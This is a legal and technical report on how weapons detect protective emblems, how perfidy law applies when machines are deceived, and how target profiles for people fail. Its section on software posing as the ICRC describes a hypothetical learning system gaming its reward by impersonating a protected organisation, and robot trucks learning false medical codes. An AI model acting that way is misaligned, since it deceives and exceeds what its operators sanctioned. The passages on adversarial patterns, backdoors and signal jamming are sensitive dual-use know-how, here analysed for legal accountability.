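In 2023, Hinck and colleagues suggested reversing the system for people on foot. Every hand-held weapon would carry a radio tag, and munitions would treat anyone without a tag as protected. This would make forging easier, because a soldier could gain protection by removing or shielding the tag. Jamming the tags would make a whole unit look unarmed.

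### Jamming and flooding

Hinck and colleagues expect enemies to jam protective signals or flood receivers with false ones. A jammer close to the munition needs little power. If the antennas are similar, the signal from a 1-watt beacon 10 kilometres away is no stronger at the munition than the signal from a 0.01-watt jammer 1 kilometre away. Engineers can make a beacon more resistant to jamming by spreading its signal over a wide band of frequencies, but this usually means using more of the spectrum or sending the message more slowly.

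The greatest threat to an ambulance's protective beacon may be jamming by its own side. Troops near the front jam the radio links of enemy drones to protect themselves. If the beacon used the same frequencies, these jammers could block its signal where the ambulance needed it.

An enemy could also flood a munition with thousands of false emblems, each broadcast with its own position. Signature checks would reject them, but each check would take time, and the munition has only seconds. It could save time by checking only messages whose stated position matches a vehicle in its path.

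### When a party stops honouring the marking

A simple calculation shows how much abuse it takes before an attacking army stops trusting a marking. Let *q* be the share of marked vehicles that are hostile, *H* the army's loss from sparing a hostile vehicle, and *C* its loss from striking a protected one. *C* includes every consequence the army cares about, such as harm to the victims, damage to its reputation, punishment, or reprisals against its own medics.

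Sparing a marked vehicle costs the attacker *qH* on average, and striking it costs (1 − *q*)*C*. A party that only weighs losses will therefore stop honouring the marking when

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a party considers striking an ambulance four times as bad as sparing a hostile vehicle, it will honour the marking until 80 per cent of marked vehicles are hostile. If it considers the two equally bad, the limit is 50 per cent. If it considers sparing a hostile vehicle four times as bad as striking an ambulance, the limit is 20 per cent. A party that doesn't care about hitting ambulances has a *C* of zero and will ignore the marking as soon as there is any abuse. An army that can plausibly blame its strikes on faulty software also has a lower *C*, because it expects less punishment.

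The formula predicts how a calculating army might behave, but it is not a legal excuse. An ambulance keeps its protection however many other vehicles have abused the emblem, and an attacker must still do everything feasible to verify each target.

Authentication can lower *q*. Suppose 150 vehicles display a painted cross, of which 100 are ambulances and 50 are hostile, so *q* is 33 per cent. An army with a limit of 20 per cent would ignore the cross. Now suppose the ambulances receive signing devices. On a given day 95 of the devices work, and the enemy has fitted stolen devices to five hostile vehicles. Five of the 100 vehicles with a valid signature are then hostile, so *q* is 5 per cent and the same army would honour the marking.

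The crews of the other five ambulances are now worse off. Their vehicles have no valid signature, perhaps because their batteries are flat or their credentials have expired. This puts them in a group of 50 vehicles with a painted cross and no valid signature. The other 45 are hostile, so *q* for the group is 90 per cent. Even the army with a limit of 80 per cent would stop sparing these ambulances, though they have the same legal protection as those with working devices. Attackers will become more suspicious of vehicles without a signature as signatures become more reliable.

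The example also assumes that the authority issuing the signatures is honest. Signatures work best against outsiders, such as an armed group that steals a few devices. But the people most likely to misuse an army's medical emblem are often its own soldiers, and their government issues the keys. If that government is willing to cheat, signatures won't reduce *q*.

Hinck and colleagues also argue that a signal that automatically stops an attack gives a stronger incentive for abuse than a painted emblem does. A person who sees a red cross can often tell whether the building beneath it is really a hospital, but an automatic signal removes that judgement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a painted cross on an ammunition truck makes a human attacker hold fire 30% of the time, and an electronic signal makes a munition hold fire 95% of the time. A false signal would then be about three times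 as useful as a false cross. A marking that weapons reliably obey would therefore attract more cheats, which raises *q* and makes armies less willing to obey it.

### Abuse that is hard to document

An army has to know *q* to use the formula, but it may have very little idea of *q* when the signal is invisible. Hinck and colleagues note that people can document the misuse of a painted emblem with photographs or witness accounts, which may lead to public condemnation. Television footage undermined Colombia's account of how its soldiers used the red cross in Operation Jaque. Cameras can't record radio signals, so if the soldiers had used a radio beacon instead, the footage would have shown the helicopter but not the misuse.

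The army that holds its fire may not notice the abuse either. A drone with a limited radio link might avoid a target because of an emblem without reporting this to its operators. Hinck and colleagues point out that even if the drone did report it, the operators might be unable to find out whether the emblem was justified.

Armed forces that can't measure how often protective markings are abused may act on false suspicions, as the submarine crew that sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* did. The crew's beliefs about abuse mattered more than the actual rate, and an invisible marking would make such beliefs harder to correct.

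Signed messages could in some ways be better evidence than photographs, because they identify the issuer. But someone has to record the message and link it to a particular vehicle. A relay can make a genuine ambulance's signal appear to come from a tank, so a recording without a photograph could wrongly implicate the ambulance's crew.

A munition that holds its fire still has its camera images and a copy of the signal. It could send them back if it has a link, or save them if its operators can recover it. Analysts could then look for marked vehicles that were carrying weapons or firing. This would give a minimum figure for *q*, because the images would not show ammunition inside a closed van.

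## Perfidy and misuse of emblems when a machine is deceived

Engineers cannot stop an army from fitting a genuine medical transmitter to a troop carrier, so the main obstacle to that trick is the law. The relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, whose drafters in the 1970s had human enemies in mind. Most of the rules apply just as well when the trick deceives a machine, but the best known, the ban on perfidy, may not.

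### The rules of 1977

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. An act is perfidious if it invites an enemy's confidence "to lead him to believe" that the law of armed conflict entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it, and if the deceiver intends to betray that confidence. The standard example is soldiers who raise a white flag, wait for the enemy to come forward and then open fire. The article also lists feigning wounds, feigning civilian status, and using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state. It doesn't list the red cross, but the ICRC includes improper use of that emblem among its examples, and Article 85 treats perfidious use of it as a grave breach.

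Ruses are lawful. Camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation all mislead the enemy, but they don't exploit his respect for legal protection.

*Perfidy and ruses of war*, an online legal guide from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), sets four conditions for unlawful perfidy. The deception must concern a protection that the law of armed conflict specifically provides. It must invite the enemy's confidence in that protection, and the deceiver must betray that confidence intentionally. Finally, someone on the enemy's side must die or be injured as a result, and damage to property does not count. If a robot truck with a false red cross destroyed ten unmanned guns and hurt nobody, it would not meet the fourth condition.

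Article 38, on improper use, is much stricter than the rule on perfidy. It prohibits any use of the red cross outside the permitted purposes, even if nobody sees the emblem. It also covers the other signs and signals in the treaties, so it prohibits sending a false medical radio message.

| Rule | What it prohibits | Must anyone be deceived? | Must anyone be hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfidy (Article 37) | Killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by betraying confidence in legal protection | Yes, but lawyers dispute whether it must be a human | Yes, or captured |
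| Improper use (Article 38) | Use of protective signs and signals outside their purpose, and any unauthorised use of the UN emblem | No | No |
| Neutral flags and uniforms (Article 39) | Any use in an armed conflict | No | No |
| Enemy flags and uniforms (Article 39) | Use during attacks, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations | No | No |
| Grave breach (Article 85) | Wilful, perfidious use of the red cross or another recognised protective sign | As for perfidy | Yes, killed or seriously injured |

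Article 39 leaves the older rules on spying and on flags at sea unchanged.

An act can break the rule against misusing emblems without breaking the rule against perfidy. Price (2020), a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, gives the example of a force that sends a few soldiers out under a flag of truce only to delay the enemy. This is improper use of the flag and fits the definition of perfidy, but it does not violate Article 37 unless someone is killed, injured or captured.

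### War crimes and customary law

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains two relevant crimes. The first is killing or wounding treacherously. Under the court's official list of elements, the accused must have invited "the confidence or belief of one or more persons" and used it to kill or injure them; capturing them is not enough. Case Matrix Network, which collects legal sources for war crimes investigators, reports no international case law on this crime, so no international judge has decided whether deceiving a machine would qualify.

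The other crime is improper use of the Geneva Conventions' emblems. The accused must have used an emblem for combatant purposes, must have known or should have known that this was prohibited, and must have caused death or serious injury by doing so. The crime does not require that any person believed the emblem, so it is the easier charge to bring when only a machine was deceived. But it applies only to international armed conflicts, and the statute has no separate crime of misusing an emblem in civil wars. The statute does prohibit treacherous killing in civil wars, but the elements of that crime refer to the confidence of "combatant adversaries" instead of "persons".

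States that have not joined Additional Protocol I are still bound by customary law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists the permission for ruses as Rule 57 and the ban on perfidy as Rule 65, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the ban also covers civil wars. Nigeria's Supreme Court held in 1972 that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations.

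Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the protocol. The US Defense Department does not accept that the customary rule covers capture, though Price points out that the American law on military commissions nevertheless makes capture by perfidy a triable offence. Operation Jaque, in which disguised Colombian soldiers captured two guerrillas without hurting anyone, would fall under the ICRC's version of the rule but not the Defense Department's. Israel also disputes how much harm the rule requires, according to *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), an article by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei for the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point.

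Lawyers also disagree about failed attempts. Article 37 doesn't mention them, though an ICRC commentary maintains that it covers them.

### Can software believe anything?

The argument about deceiving machines began with computer hacking. Price imagines an enemy that sends malicious software, disguised as an update from the manufacturer, to the pacemakers of senior defence officials. The pacemakers install it and malfunction, killing some of the officials. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about a similar case. Most considered it perfidy. The others argued that confidence "presupposes human involvement" and that no human had trusted anyone.

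Price sides with the minority, mainly for textual reasons. He argues that an adversary is a person or a group of people, because an army can kill, injure or capture people but can only destroy or seize things. Article 37 also requires an act meant to lead the adversary "to believe" in legal protection, and computers process information without believing it. The Rome Statute's elements and the American law on military commissions both refer explicitly to persons.

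Price also argues that states should not extend the rule. A pacemaker accepts an update because the data meet programmed conditions, regardless of the sender's legal status. If the legal test were whether software had relied on a claim to protection, designers might program it to log "accepted due to civilian status." Price adds that the law lets armies use the enemy's passwords because every army is responsible for guarding its own, and he thinks armies should be responsible for guarding their computers too.

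The Hague Regulations of 1907, which are still in force, might cover the deception of a machine because they forbid killing or wounding "treacherously" and do not mention belief. In *Law-of-War Perfidy*, Sean Watts argues that later treaties narrowed this broad idea of betrayal to a technical term. Price accepts that "treacherously" is wide enough to include tricking a computer, but considers it too vague to settle whether the law prohibits that.

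Two of the three lawyers who now argue against the textual reading used to favour it. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) preferred the view that machines only execute their programming, though he thought perfidy would be easier to argue if the software misled a human operator into cancelling a strike. In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, Velenczei (2025) called an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived under Article 37 "highly limited, if not impossible". In their joint article with White, they reach the opposite conclusion without discussing the change.

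White and colleagues propose a functional reading, which asks whether a signal of protection induces its recipient, human or machine, to act as the duty to respect protection requires. If a weapon's software classifies a vehicle as an ambulance and therefore withholds a lawful attack, it has relied on the signal. The ban is meant to keep protective signs trustworthy, and deceiving software damages that trust too. They describe a "compliance paradox": the more carefully an army programs its weapons to spare protected people, the easier those weapons are to exploit. If the law allowed this exploitation, the army would have a reason to remove the restraint.

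Price's objections are much stronger for pacemakers than for emblem detectors, because nobody programs a pacemaker to apply the law of armed conflict. A munition that holds fire when it detects a red cross does so because people decided in advance to respect the emblem, and a false cross exploits that decision. The comparison with passwords doesn't work for emblems either, because an army can change its passwords every day, while the red cross is useful only if everybody knows it and it stays the same. Price himself makes this point about flags and emblems.

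The functional reading therefore better captures the purpose of Article 37, but it is harder to apply in criminal law. The elements of treacherous killing refer to the confidence of "persons" or, in civil wars, "combatant adversaries", and the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve doubts in favour of the accused. White and colleagues don't address this. A state could thus violate Article 37 by deceiving a munition even if none of its soldiers committed the crime of treacherous killing.

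### A convoy that transmits humanitarian codes

White and colleagues begin with a hypothetical attack. At dusk, a surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation convoy, and have digital signatures that match a register of protected vehicles. The system labels them medical and recommends not attacking them. A second system, which controls the weapons, follows the recommendation and holds fire. Minutes later the vehicles, which are unmanned carriers, launch loitering munitions that kill or injure some of the defenders.

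On the functional reading, this is perfidy. The convoy pretended to be protected, the defending software held back as the law requires, and the attackers took advantage of this to hurt people. White and colleagues' definition requires harm to people, so it would not cover a convoy that destroyed only robots.

On the textual reading, the attackers committed perfidy if an officer saw the label "medical" on a screen and let the convoy pass, because they deceived a person, but not if nobody was looking at the screen. Their conduct is the same in both cases, and they probably wouldn't know which had happened. Price recognises a similar problem with pacemakers. The attack would be perfidy if the owner had to approve the update on a phone, but not if the device installed it automatically. He admits that the distinction looks arbitrary, but answers that the wrong lies in deceiving people, since the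 victims were lawful targets anyway.

The convoy's false code may be unlawful even on the textual reading, because Article 38 covers the signals in the treaties. Annex I allows such codes for road vehicles only by special agreement between the warring parties, but if they had one, transmitting it falsely would be improper use. The false entries in the digital register are harder to classify. No treaty yet recognises a digital emblem, and the Tallinn experts could not agree whether an email from a fake "@icrc.org" address breaks the rule.

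Criminal liability is even less certain. The Rome Statute's crime of improper use refers to "distinctive emblems", and a radio code is a signal rather than an emblem. A commander could use such a code to pose as an ambulance convoy, kill the people whose weapons had not fired because of it, and have a reasonable defence to charges of both perfidy and improper use. This poor result is the best practical argument for treating induced restraint as reliance.

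### A cross, a sticker and a civilian car

The dispute matters least when the false marking is an ordinary painted cross. Suppose soldiers paint one on a truck with a machine gun in the back. They violate Article 38 as soon as they display it, whatever the enemy's weapons do. If a munition then does not attack the truck because of the cross, and the truck's crew kill someone, the act is perfidy under the functional reading. Under the textual reading it probably is not if only the munition detected the cross, though a prosecutor could argue that a visible cross invites the confidence of every enemy soldier within sight. In an international conflict, the prosecutor would hardly need that argument, because the soldiers used the emblem for combatant purposes and somebody died, so the crime of improper use would fit. The Rome Statute does not provide that charge in a civil war, so the prosecutor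 would have to show that the soldiers had invited the confidence of "combatant adversaries" and not just deceived a munition.

Now suppose the soldiers use a sticker that looks like random speckles to people but the munition's detector labels as a red cross. Article 38 prohibits misuse of the emblem, but the speckles are probably not an emblem, and they are hardly an imitation of one, since no person would confuse the two. Price, who discusses this trick, wants states to extend the rule on improper use to images "intended to appear as such an emblem to a machine". White and colleagues think Article 37 already covers the trick if the soldiers exploit the resulting restraint to attack, because the effect resembles that of a false emblem. Their argument also covers radio noise that means nothing to a person but is classified by software as a medical convoy.

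Extending Article 38 would be a more complete solution. Article 37 applies only if someone is killed, injured or captured, so even on the functional reading an army could use speckled stickers to move its ammunition trucks safely. Each trip would give the enemy another reason to remove the red cross from its weapons' software. Price's amendment would prohibit the sticker itself, just as the present rule prohibits a painted cross. But it would require a new agreement between states, whereas the functional reading only requires them to accept an interpretation.

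Article 38 doesn't apply to a pattern that makes a tank look like a civilian car, because civilians have no emblem. The pattern could still be perfidy, which includes feigning civilian status in order to kill, or it could be camouflage, which includes hiding from a sensor. Kwik suggests that the difference may depend on the label the software assigns. A pattern that only makes the tank invisible to the software resembles camouflage, but one that produces the label "civilian" starts to look like perfidy.

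Many weapons ignore anything that doesn't match their target profile, including cars, trees and haystacks. If a pattern on a tank makes such a weapon label it "car", the weapon ignores the tank because it has found no target, and no rule protecting civilians has been exploited. The label alone therefore can't settle whether the trick is perfidy. The functional reading should count it as perfidy only if the weapon had a rule to spare civilian vehicles, the pattern triggered that rule, and the tank's crew used the opportunity to kill. On the textual reading, a pattern that deceives only software is a ruse whether or not the weapon had such a rule. If the crew built a wooden van around the tank to fool people and then opened fire, it would be perfidy on both readings.

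Software that misclassifies an enemy tank as friendly has not classified it as legally protected. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15* analyses a similar case, in which hackers swap the two armies' symbols on a force-tracking screen and pilots call off an air strike. This is not perfidy, because the law of armed conflict does not protect soldiers from friendly fire. Whether it is improper use of enemy emblems depends on whether a symbol on a screen counts as an emblem, which lawyers dispute.

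Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a detector falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military building, so that the weapon cancels its attack to avoid excessive civilian deaths. Using real civilians as shields is unlawful. Kwik is initially inclined to think that using imaginary civilians is different because nobody is in danger, but he accepts that lawyers could reasonably disagree.

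### When a pattern makes a weapon strike civilians

A deceiver can also cause a weapon to attack civilians. Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024) describes a fictional conflict between two armies, Alpha and Beta. Alpha occupies a town and guards it with automatic sentry guns. Beta secretly gives people at the market turtle figurines whose shells have a pattern that the guns' software classifies as a rifle. The guns kill dozens of civilians on their way home, and the scandal forces Alpha to withdraw the guns.

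This is not perfidy, since nobody feigned protected status. It matters which side attacked the civilians, because the attacker has the duties of distinction and precaution and must not cause excessive civilian harm. If each side can plausibly say that the other was the attacker, neither might accept these duties.

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Using a plastic turtle is not an act of violence, but lawyers faced a similar difficulty with computer code. Many now accept that an operation is an attack if the people conducting it can foresee that it will cause death, injury or damage. Kwik applies this test to patterns and to poisoning, which means corrupting the data used to train the enemy's software. His answer depends on what the deceiver wants and can foresee.

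| What the deceiver wants | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|
| The weapon strikes its own side | Yes |
| The weapon strikes civilians | Yes |
| The weapon wastes its fire, no matter on what | Yes, if the deceiver can reasonably foresee the harm |
| The weapon becomes less accurate in general | Yes, if the deceiver can reasonably foresee the harm |
| The weapon ignores the deceiver's troops | Usually not, though a broader definition of attack might include it |

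Beta wanted the guns to shoot civilians, so by this test handing out the turtles was an attack on civilians and probably a war crime. The same would be true of an agent who stuck a pattern on an ambulance so that munitions classified it as a troop carrier.

The third and fourth rows are more controversial. Under the Oslo Manual of 2020, another unofficial guide by legal experts, hackers who interfere with a weapon without fully controlling it take over the attacker's duties if they choose the target, or if they intend the weapon to strike civilians or fire indiscriminately. If they merely foresee indiscriminate fire, those duties remain with the weapon's owner. Kwik would transfer the duties in that case too, because even a careful owner often can't detect an adversarial pattern before it takes effect. The military lawyer William Boothby takes a narrower view, arguing that a party that just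 deflects violence from its intended target has "parried" it and has not made the weapon its own.

One of Kwik's examples shows why the boundary is hard to draw. In the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led German bombers to hit civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. If foreseeable harm were always enough to make a deception an attack, Britain would have been attacking its own civilians, which is an odd description of what happened. Boothby's idea of a parry fits the case better. Kwik's argument about undetectable patterns doesn't distinguish an attack from a parry here, since the Germans could not easily detect the false reports either. But his test has an advantage when the deceiver redirects fire towards the other side's civilians, because under it the party that knows about the pattern has a duty to consider them.

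Timing also affects whether a deception counts as an attack. If Beta poisons training data for a gun that Alpha may deploy next month in an unknown place, Beta can't foresee much, so Kwik considers poisoning less likely to qualify. A backdoor, a hidden flaw that the deceiver can trigger at a chosen moment, is the most likely to qualify.

Alpha still has its own obligations. Kwik insists that the owner must keep monitoring its weapons, protect them against foreseeable tricks and intervene when they malfunction. Beta's crime would not excuse Alpha if Alpha had known that patterned objects made its guns misidentify targets and had left the guns switched on beside a market.

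### Software that learns to pose as the ICRC

In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, describe a deception that, unlike those above, nobody designed. An army installs software to defend its computer network and trains it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The software earns rewards for reducing the number of successful cyberattacks. It learns from past data that hackers attack ICRC systems less often. It already has permission to create decoys, so it disguises the army's network as the ICRC's.

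Kwik and Wiese offer no experiment in which a system did this. They argue from abilities that such software has or is acquiring, and each step of their argument is plausible. The reward contains nothing about the law, and the disguise works if the attackers respect the ICRC.

Perfidy requires an intention to betray, so lack of intent would probably rule it out. A purely defensive disguise also injures nobody. For improper use of emblems, Kwik and Wiese conclude that the operators' ignorance makes no difference, because the prohibition is absolute and doesn't depend on successful deception. It also doesn't matter whether the disguise fools a person or the enemy's software.

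Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross whether or not it is intentional, but it prohibits misuse of other protective signs, such as the flag of truce and the blue shield for cultural property, only if it is deliberate. If the software used the blue shield to pass as a museum, the army could argue that nobody had misused the sign deliberately. That defence would fail once the operators noticed the disguise and left it running, because the misuse would then be deliberate.

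It is also unclear what counts as displaying an emblem on a network. A fake website with a red cross on it clearly does, but a domain name, an internet address or a pattern of traffic may not be a sign at all. The CCDCOE's legal guide discusses hackers who send false messages through an ICRC phone app called "e-Red Cross". It concludes that this is arguably a violation, partly because the law protects the words "Red Cross" as well as the emblem. Kwik and Wiese think the defensive software would be permitted to imitate an ordinary civilian network as long as nobody used the disguise to kill, injure or capture anyone.

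They suggest training the software further on which names, signs and addresses it must never imitate, though they admit that this is difficult to combine with reinforcement learning. They also recommend the ICRC's signed digital emblem, ADEM, because software is very unlikely to forge its certificates. ADEM would help only if attackers stopped trusting unsigned claims, but under its draft specification even an unsigned emblem marks a system as protected.

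The same thing could happen outside computer networks. An army might train robot trucks to survive by varying their radio signals, and leave medical codes among the signals they can send. If the enemy's weapons are programmed not to attack vehicles that send those codes, the trucks may well learn to transmit them. White and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of perfidy and leave open how foreseeable the behaviour must be before the army is responsible. An army that gave its trucks the codes, rewarded survival and never checked what they transmitted would have a weak argument that it could not have foreseen the behaviour.

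### Proving that somebody designed the deception

A state accused of perfidy could therefore blame its software. White and colleagues expect this defence and think testing it will require forensic access to the system, an understanding of what the system can do, and records of how its designers built it.

The most useful record of what an adversarial pattern was meant to do is the program that produced it. Designers normally give such a program a numerical goal. They wanted to hide a tank if the goal was to lower the detector's score for "tank", and to imitate protection if it was to raise the score for "red cross". Kwik draws the same distinction in legal terms, arguing that intent to abuse the law is easier to establish when the deceiver knowingly makes the detector assign a protected label. A deceiver without access to the enemy's software may know only that the weapons stopped shooting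 at soldiers who wore the pattern, not that the detector had labelled them ICRC staff.

Without the design records, investigators could test captured patterns on the detector. Suppose it has ten labels other than "tank", two of them protective, and that a pattern made only to hide tanks is equally likely to produce any of the ten. One protective label would prove little, since it would happen by chance one time in five. If five independently designed patterns all produced protective labels, the probability of a coincidence would be

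0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03 per cent

or about 1 in 3,000. In reality the labels are not equally likely, because a disguised tank probably resembles an ambulance more than it resembles a dam. Investigators would have to make tank-hiding patterns of their own and count how often those produced a protective label. They would also have to check that the five captured patterns weren't variations on a single design, which would count as only one piece of evidence.

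The victim's side would need to hand over its detector for this test, and it may refuse for fear of helping the enemy design better patterns. The functional reading would also require evidence from its logs that the weapon held fire because of the protective label. If the weapon had only lost track of the vehicle, the label would not have caused the restraint, whatever the enemy intended.

False crosses and medical codes are easier to interpret than patterns because they have one established meaning. A person has to paint a cross on a gun truck, but a learning system could transmit a false code, so investigators would look at whether its designers had supplied the code, what they had rewarded, and whether operators had received reports of earlier transmissions. They would also look at the timing of the attack. If munitions were loaded and programmed to launch as soon as the convoy had passed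 the enemy's guns, the plan depended on the guns holding fire.

Article 36 of the protocol may produce some of this evidence in advance, because it requires states to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. If reviewers had warned that a robot truck could learn to transmit medical codes and the army had fielded it unchanged, the army could not call the result unforeseen. But states rarely publish these reviews, so an outside investigator would probably need the army's cooperation or a leaked copy.

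## Uniforms, weapons and postures as cues for attack

A uniform marks people an attacker may fight, unlike a red cross, which marks people to spare. Soldiers wear uniforms partly so that the enemy can leave everyone else alone. But uniforms are also an obvious feature to include in the target profile of any weapon built to attack people.

### The duty to be recognisable

Article 44 of Additional Protocol I requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing to attack. Fighters who can't always do so, such as guerrillas, remain combatants if they carry their weapons openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them moving into position for an attack. Fighters who don't meet this standard lose the right to prisoner-of-war status, but their captors must still give them equivalent protection. The article does not change the general practice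 that regular troops wear uniforms.

Soldiers may lawfully wear camouflage. The rule requires only that an enemy who sees them can tell that they are soldiers.

A uniform alone doesn't make its wearer a lawful target, because medics, chaplains, and wounded or surrendering soldiers wear uniforms too. Someone in civilian clothing may not be a civilian, but the protocol presumes that they are in case of doubt.

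### A target profile for people

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, gives a simple hypothetical example of how a weapon might identify enemy troops. It would look for every heat signature the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A fuller profile could add clothing, movement and location, and each of these cues produces its own errors.

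| Cue | Protected people who may match | Fighters who may not match |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage, helmet, body armour | Medics, wounded soldiers, hunters, journalists | Fighters in civilian clothes |
| Long object in the hands | Farmers with tools, camera crews, police officers | Drone pilots, soldiers with pistols |
| Running, crouching, moving in single file | Families fleeing shelling, stretcher-bearers | Soldiers lying in ambush |
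| Presence in a trench or a marked area | Medics, prisoners, residents who stayed behind | Soldiers who have moved elsewhere |

Developers could program a system to attack only people who match every cue. If each of the four cues wrongly matched 10 per cent of civilians, and the errors were independent, one civilian in 10,000 would match all four. Under the same assumption, if each cue matched 90 per cent of military medics, about 66 per cent of them would match all four. Combining cues can therefore protect civilians well, but it does little for medics, the wounded and soldiers who surrender, because they look almost the same as soldiers who are fighting.

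The British group Article 36 argues in a 2019 policy note by Maya Brehm that no combination of such cues, even a firearm together with the person's clothing, gestures, height and location, would establish that the law allows an attack. A camera would record the same thing whether a civilian stole weapons from a military base for personal gain or to help the enemy, but according to the ICRC, the first civilian is still protected while the second is a lawful target during the theft.

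Brehm also points to "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men whose characteristics or behaviour supposedly indicate terrorism. People made the decisions in those strikes, but the categories they used weakened the protection of civilian men of "military age", who can't change their sex or age as easily as a soldier can take off a uniform.

People also make these mistakes without software. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller describe an incident in Afghanistan in which American soldiers shot at a group of women and girls who were cutting grass. Earlier attacks in the area had led the soldiers to expect hostility. They mistook the farmers for men because the farmers were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them, and they mistook the sickles for guns. One woman died and four other people were injured.

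Trabucco and Heller suggest that machines might eventually do better because they don't get tired or frightened. They cite an experiment in which people who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Software has no such bias, but it could still make the same mistakes as the soldiers if its profile relied on location, clothing and the shape of a tool.

### Protected people who match

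A soldier who has been shot in the leg and lies in a trench beside his rifle is hors de combat if he can no longer defend himself and doesn't try to fight. Sparrow's example profile would match him as well as it did before he was shot, because he is still warm and still within half a metre of a firearm. The ICRC notes that wounded soldiers may also gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical care. Software that used movement as a cue could easily classify such an approach as an attack.

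A soldier who surrenders by dropping his rifle at his feet has the same problem until he steps away from the rifle. The ICRC adds that laying down a weapon before raising one's hands can look much like preparing to shoulder it in sensor data.

A military medic wears the same camouflage as the infantry, with an armlet on the left arm. If the cross on the armlet is 6 centimetres wide and the munition carries the 640-pixel camera from the earlier examples, the cross would cover about two pixels at 100 metres and eight at 28 metres. At 15 metres per second, a moderate speed for a small drone, the munition would then be less than two seconds from impact. A camera on the medic's right might not see the armlet at all. Medics may also carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so the profile could match their weapons as well as their uniforms.

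Civilians wear camouflage for hunting, for outdoor work, or because army surplus is cheap and warm. A detector trained on uniforms may be unable to tell a soldier from a farmer in the same jacket. Smaller signs are no more reliable. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have marked themselves with coloured tape, which anyone can buy. In occupied Bucha in 2022, some residents wore white armbands to show that they were harmless, but Russian soldiers wore them too.

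Journalists are civilians under the protocol, but many wear helmets and body armour in war zones, as soldiers do. No treaty gives them a protective emblem, and the word "PRESS" is usually on the chest and back, where a drone's camera can't see it from directly overhead. In Baghdad in 2007, the crew of an American helicopter mistook a Reuters photographer's camera for a rocket launcher and killed him.

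### Have drones already selected people?

Anti-personnel mines have selected people without an operator for well over a century, using weight or a tripwire. There is much less public evidence of drones doing so. In October 2025 the ICRC still described autonomous weapons as currently being used against objects rather than people.

The best-known recent case is the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ruberry reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The headline of a German report by Niemeyer (2026) goes further: *Die Drohne entscheidet selbst, wen sie tötet* ("The drone itself decides whom it kills"). The evidence doesn't support that, because even if software chose the final target, it was apparently searching for an object at a petrol station, not for people.

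The drone could probably have looked for people too. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) identifies the minicomputer in the wreckage as an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Small computers like this can run a person detector, and "person" or "pedestrian" is a standard label in public collections of training images. An army would have little technical difficulty adding people to the target profile, but it would find excluding protected people much harder.

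In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones and other weapons had hunted down retreating troops in Libya in 2020. The panel described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had killed anybody in this mode. The manufacturer, STM, later said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. STM has a reputation to protect, but the panel published nothing that disproves its claim.

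Other claims of this kind are just as hard to assess. Trabucco and Heller report that Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones have autonomous functions, but that a person normally supervises both and it is unclear whether either has ever operated unsupervised. They also cite an accuracy of nearly 95 per cent for PatScan, a commercial scanner that finds weapons on people walking through a doorway or turnstile. It scans people one at a time and at close range, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a drone could find rifles in a wood.

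McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting decisions completely. The fear is reasonable, since jamming a radio link can't stop a drone that doesn't need one. But it is still a forecast, and none of these sources documents a drone that selected and killed a person for matching a profile.

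### Why it is hard to surrender to a machine

Sparrow first argues that software can find a soldier in an image more easily than it can tell that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up. Signs of surrender also vary between countries and between types of unit. The ICRC notes that even the white flag is ambiguous, because states such as France and Belgium interpret it as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, interpret it as a wish to negotiate.

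For this reason, Sparrow thinks that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control. They also intend to make this so plain to the enemy that nobody could reasonably miss it. The weapon would then have to distinguish real surrender from feigned surrender, the classic form of perfidy. If it couldn't, soldiers could raise their hands whenever it appeared and start fighting again when it left.

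Trabucco and Heller reject much of this. Under Article 41 of the protocol, a person is hors de combat if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". In their view, a weapon needs to recognise only clear signs of surrender, such as raised hands or a white flag, and does not need to understand the context.

They are right that the article doesn't require mind-reading. A weapon that spared everyone with empty, raised hands would avoid many unlawful killings, even if some of them were pretending. But states disagree about their other example, the white flag, and an exhausted soldier may make his intention clear to a person without using any gesture on the software's list. Sparrow's pessimism about perception is also dated. In 2015 he wrote that robust real-time object recognition on a moving machine was beyond even the best systems, but detectors on cheap drones now do a limited version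 of it.

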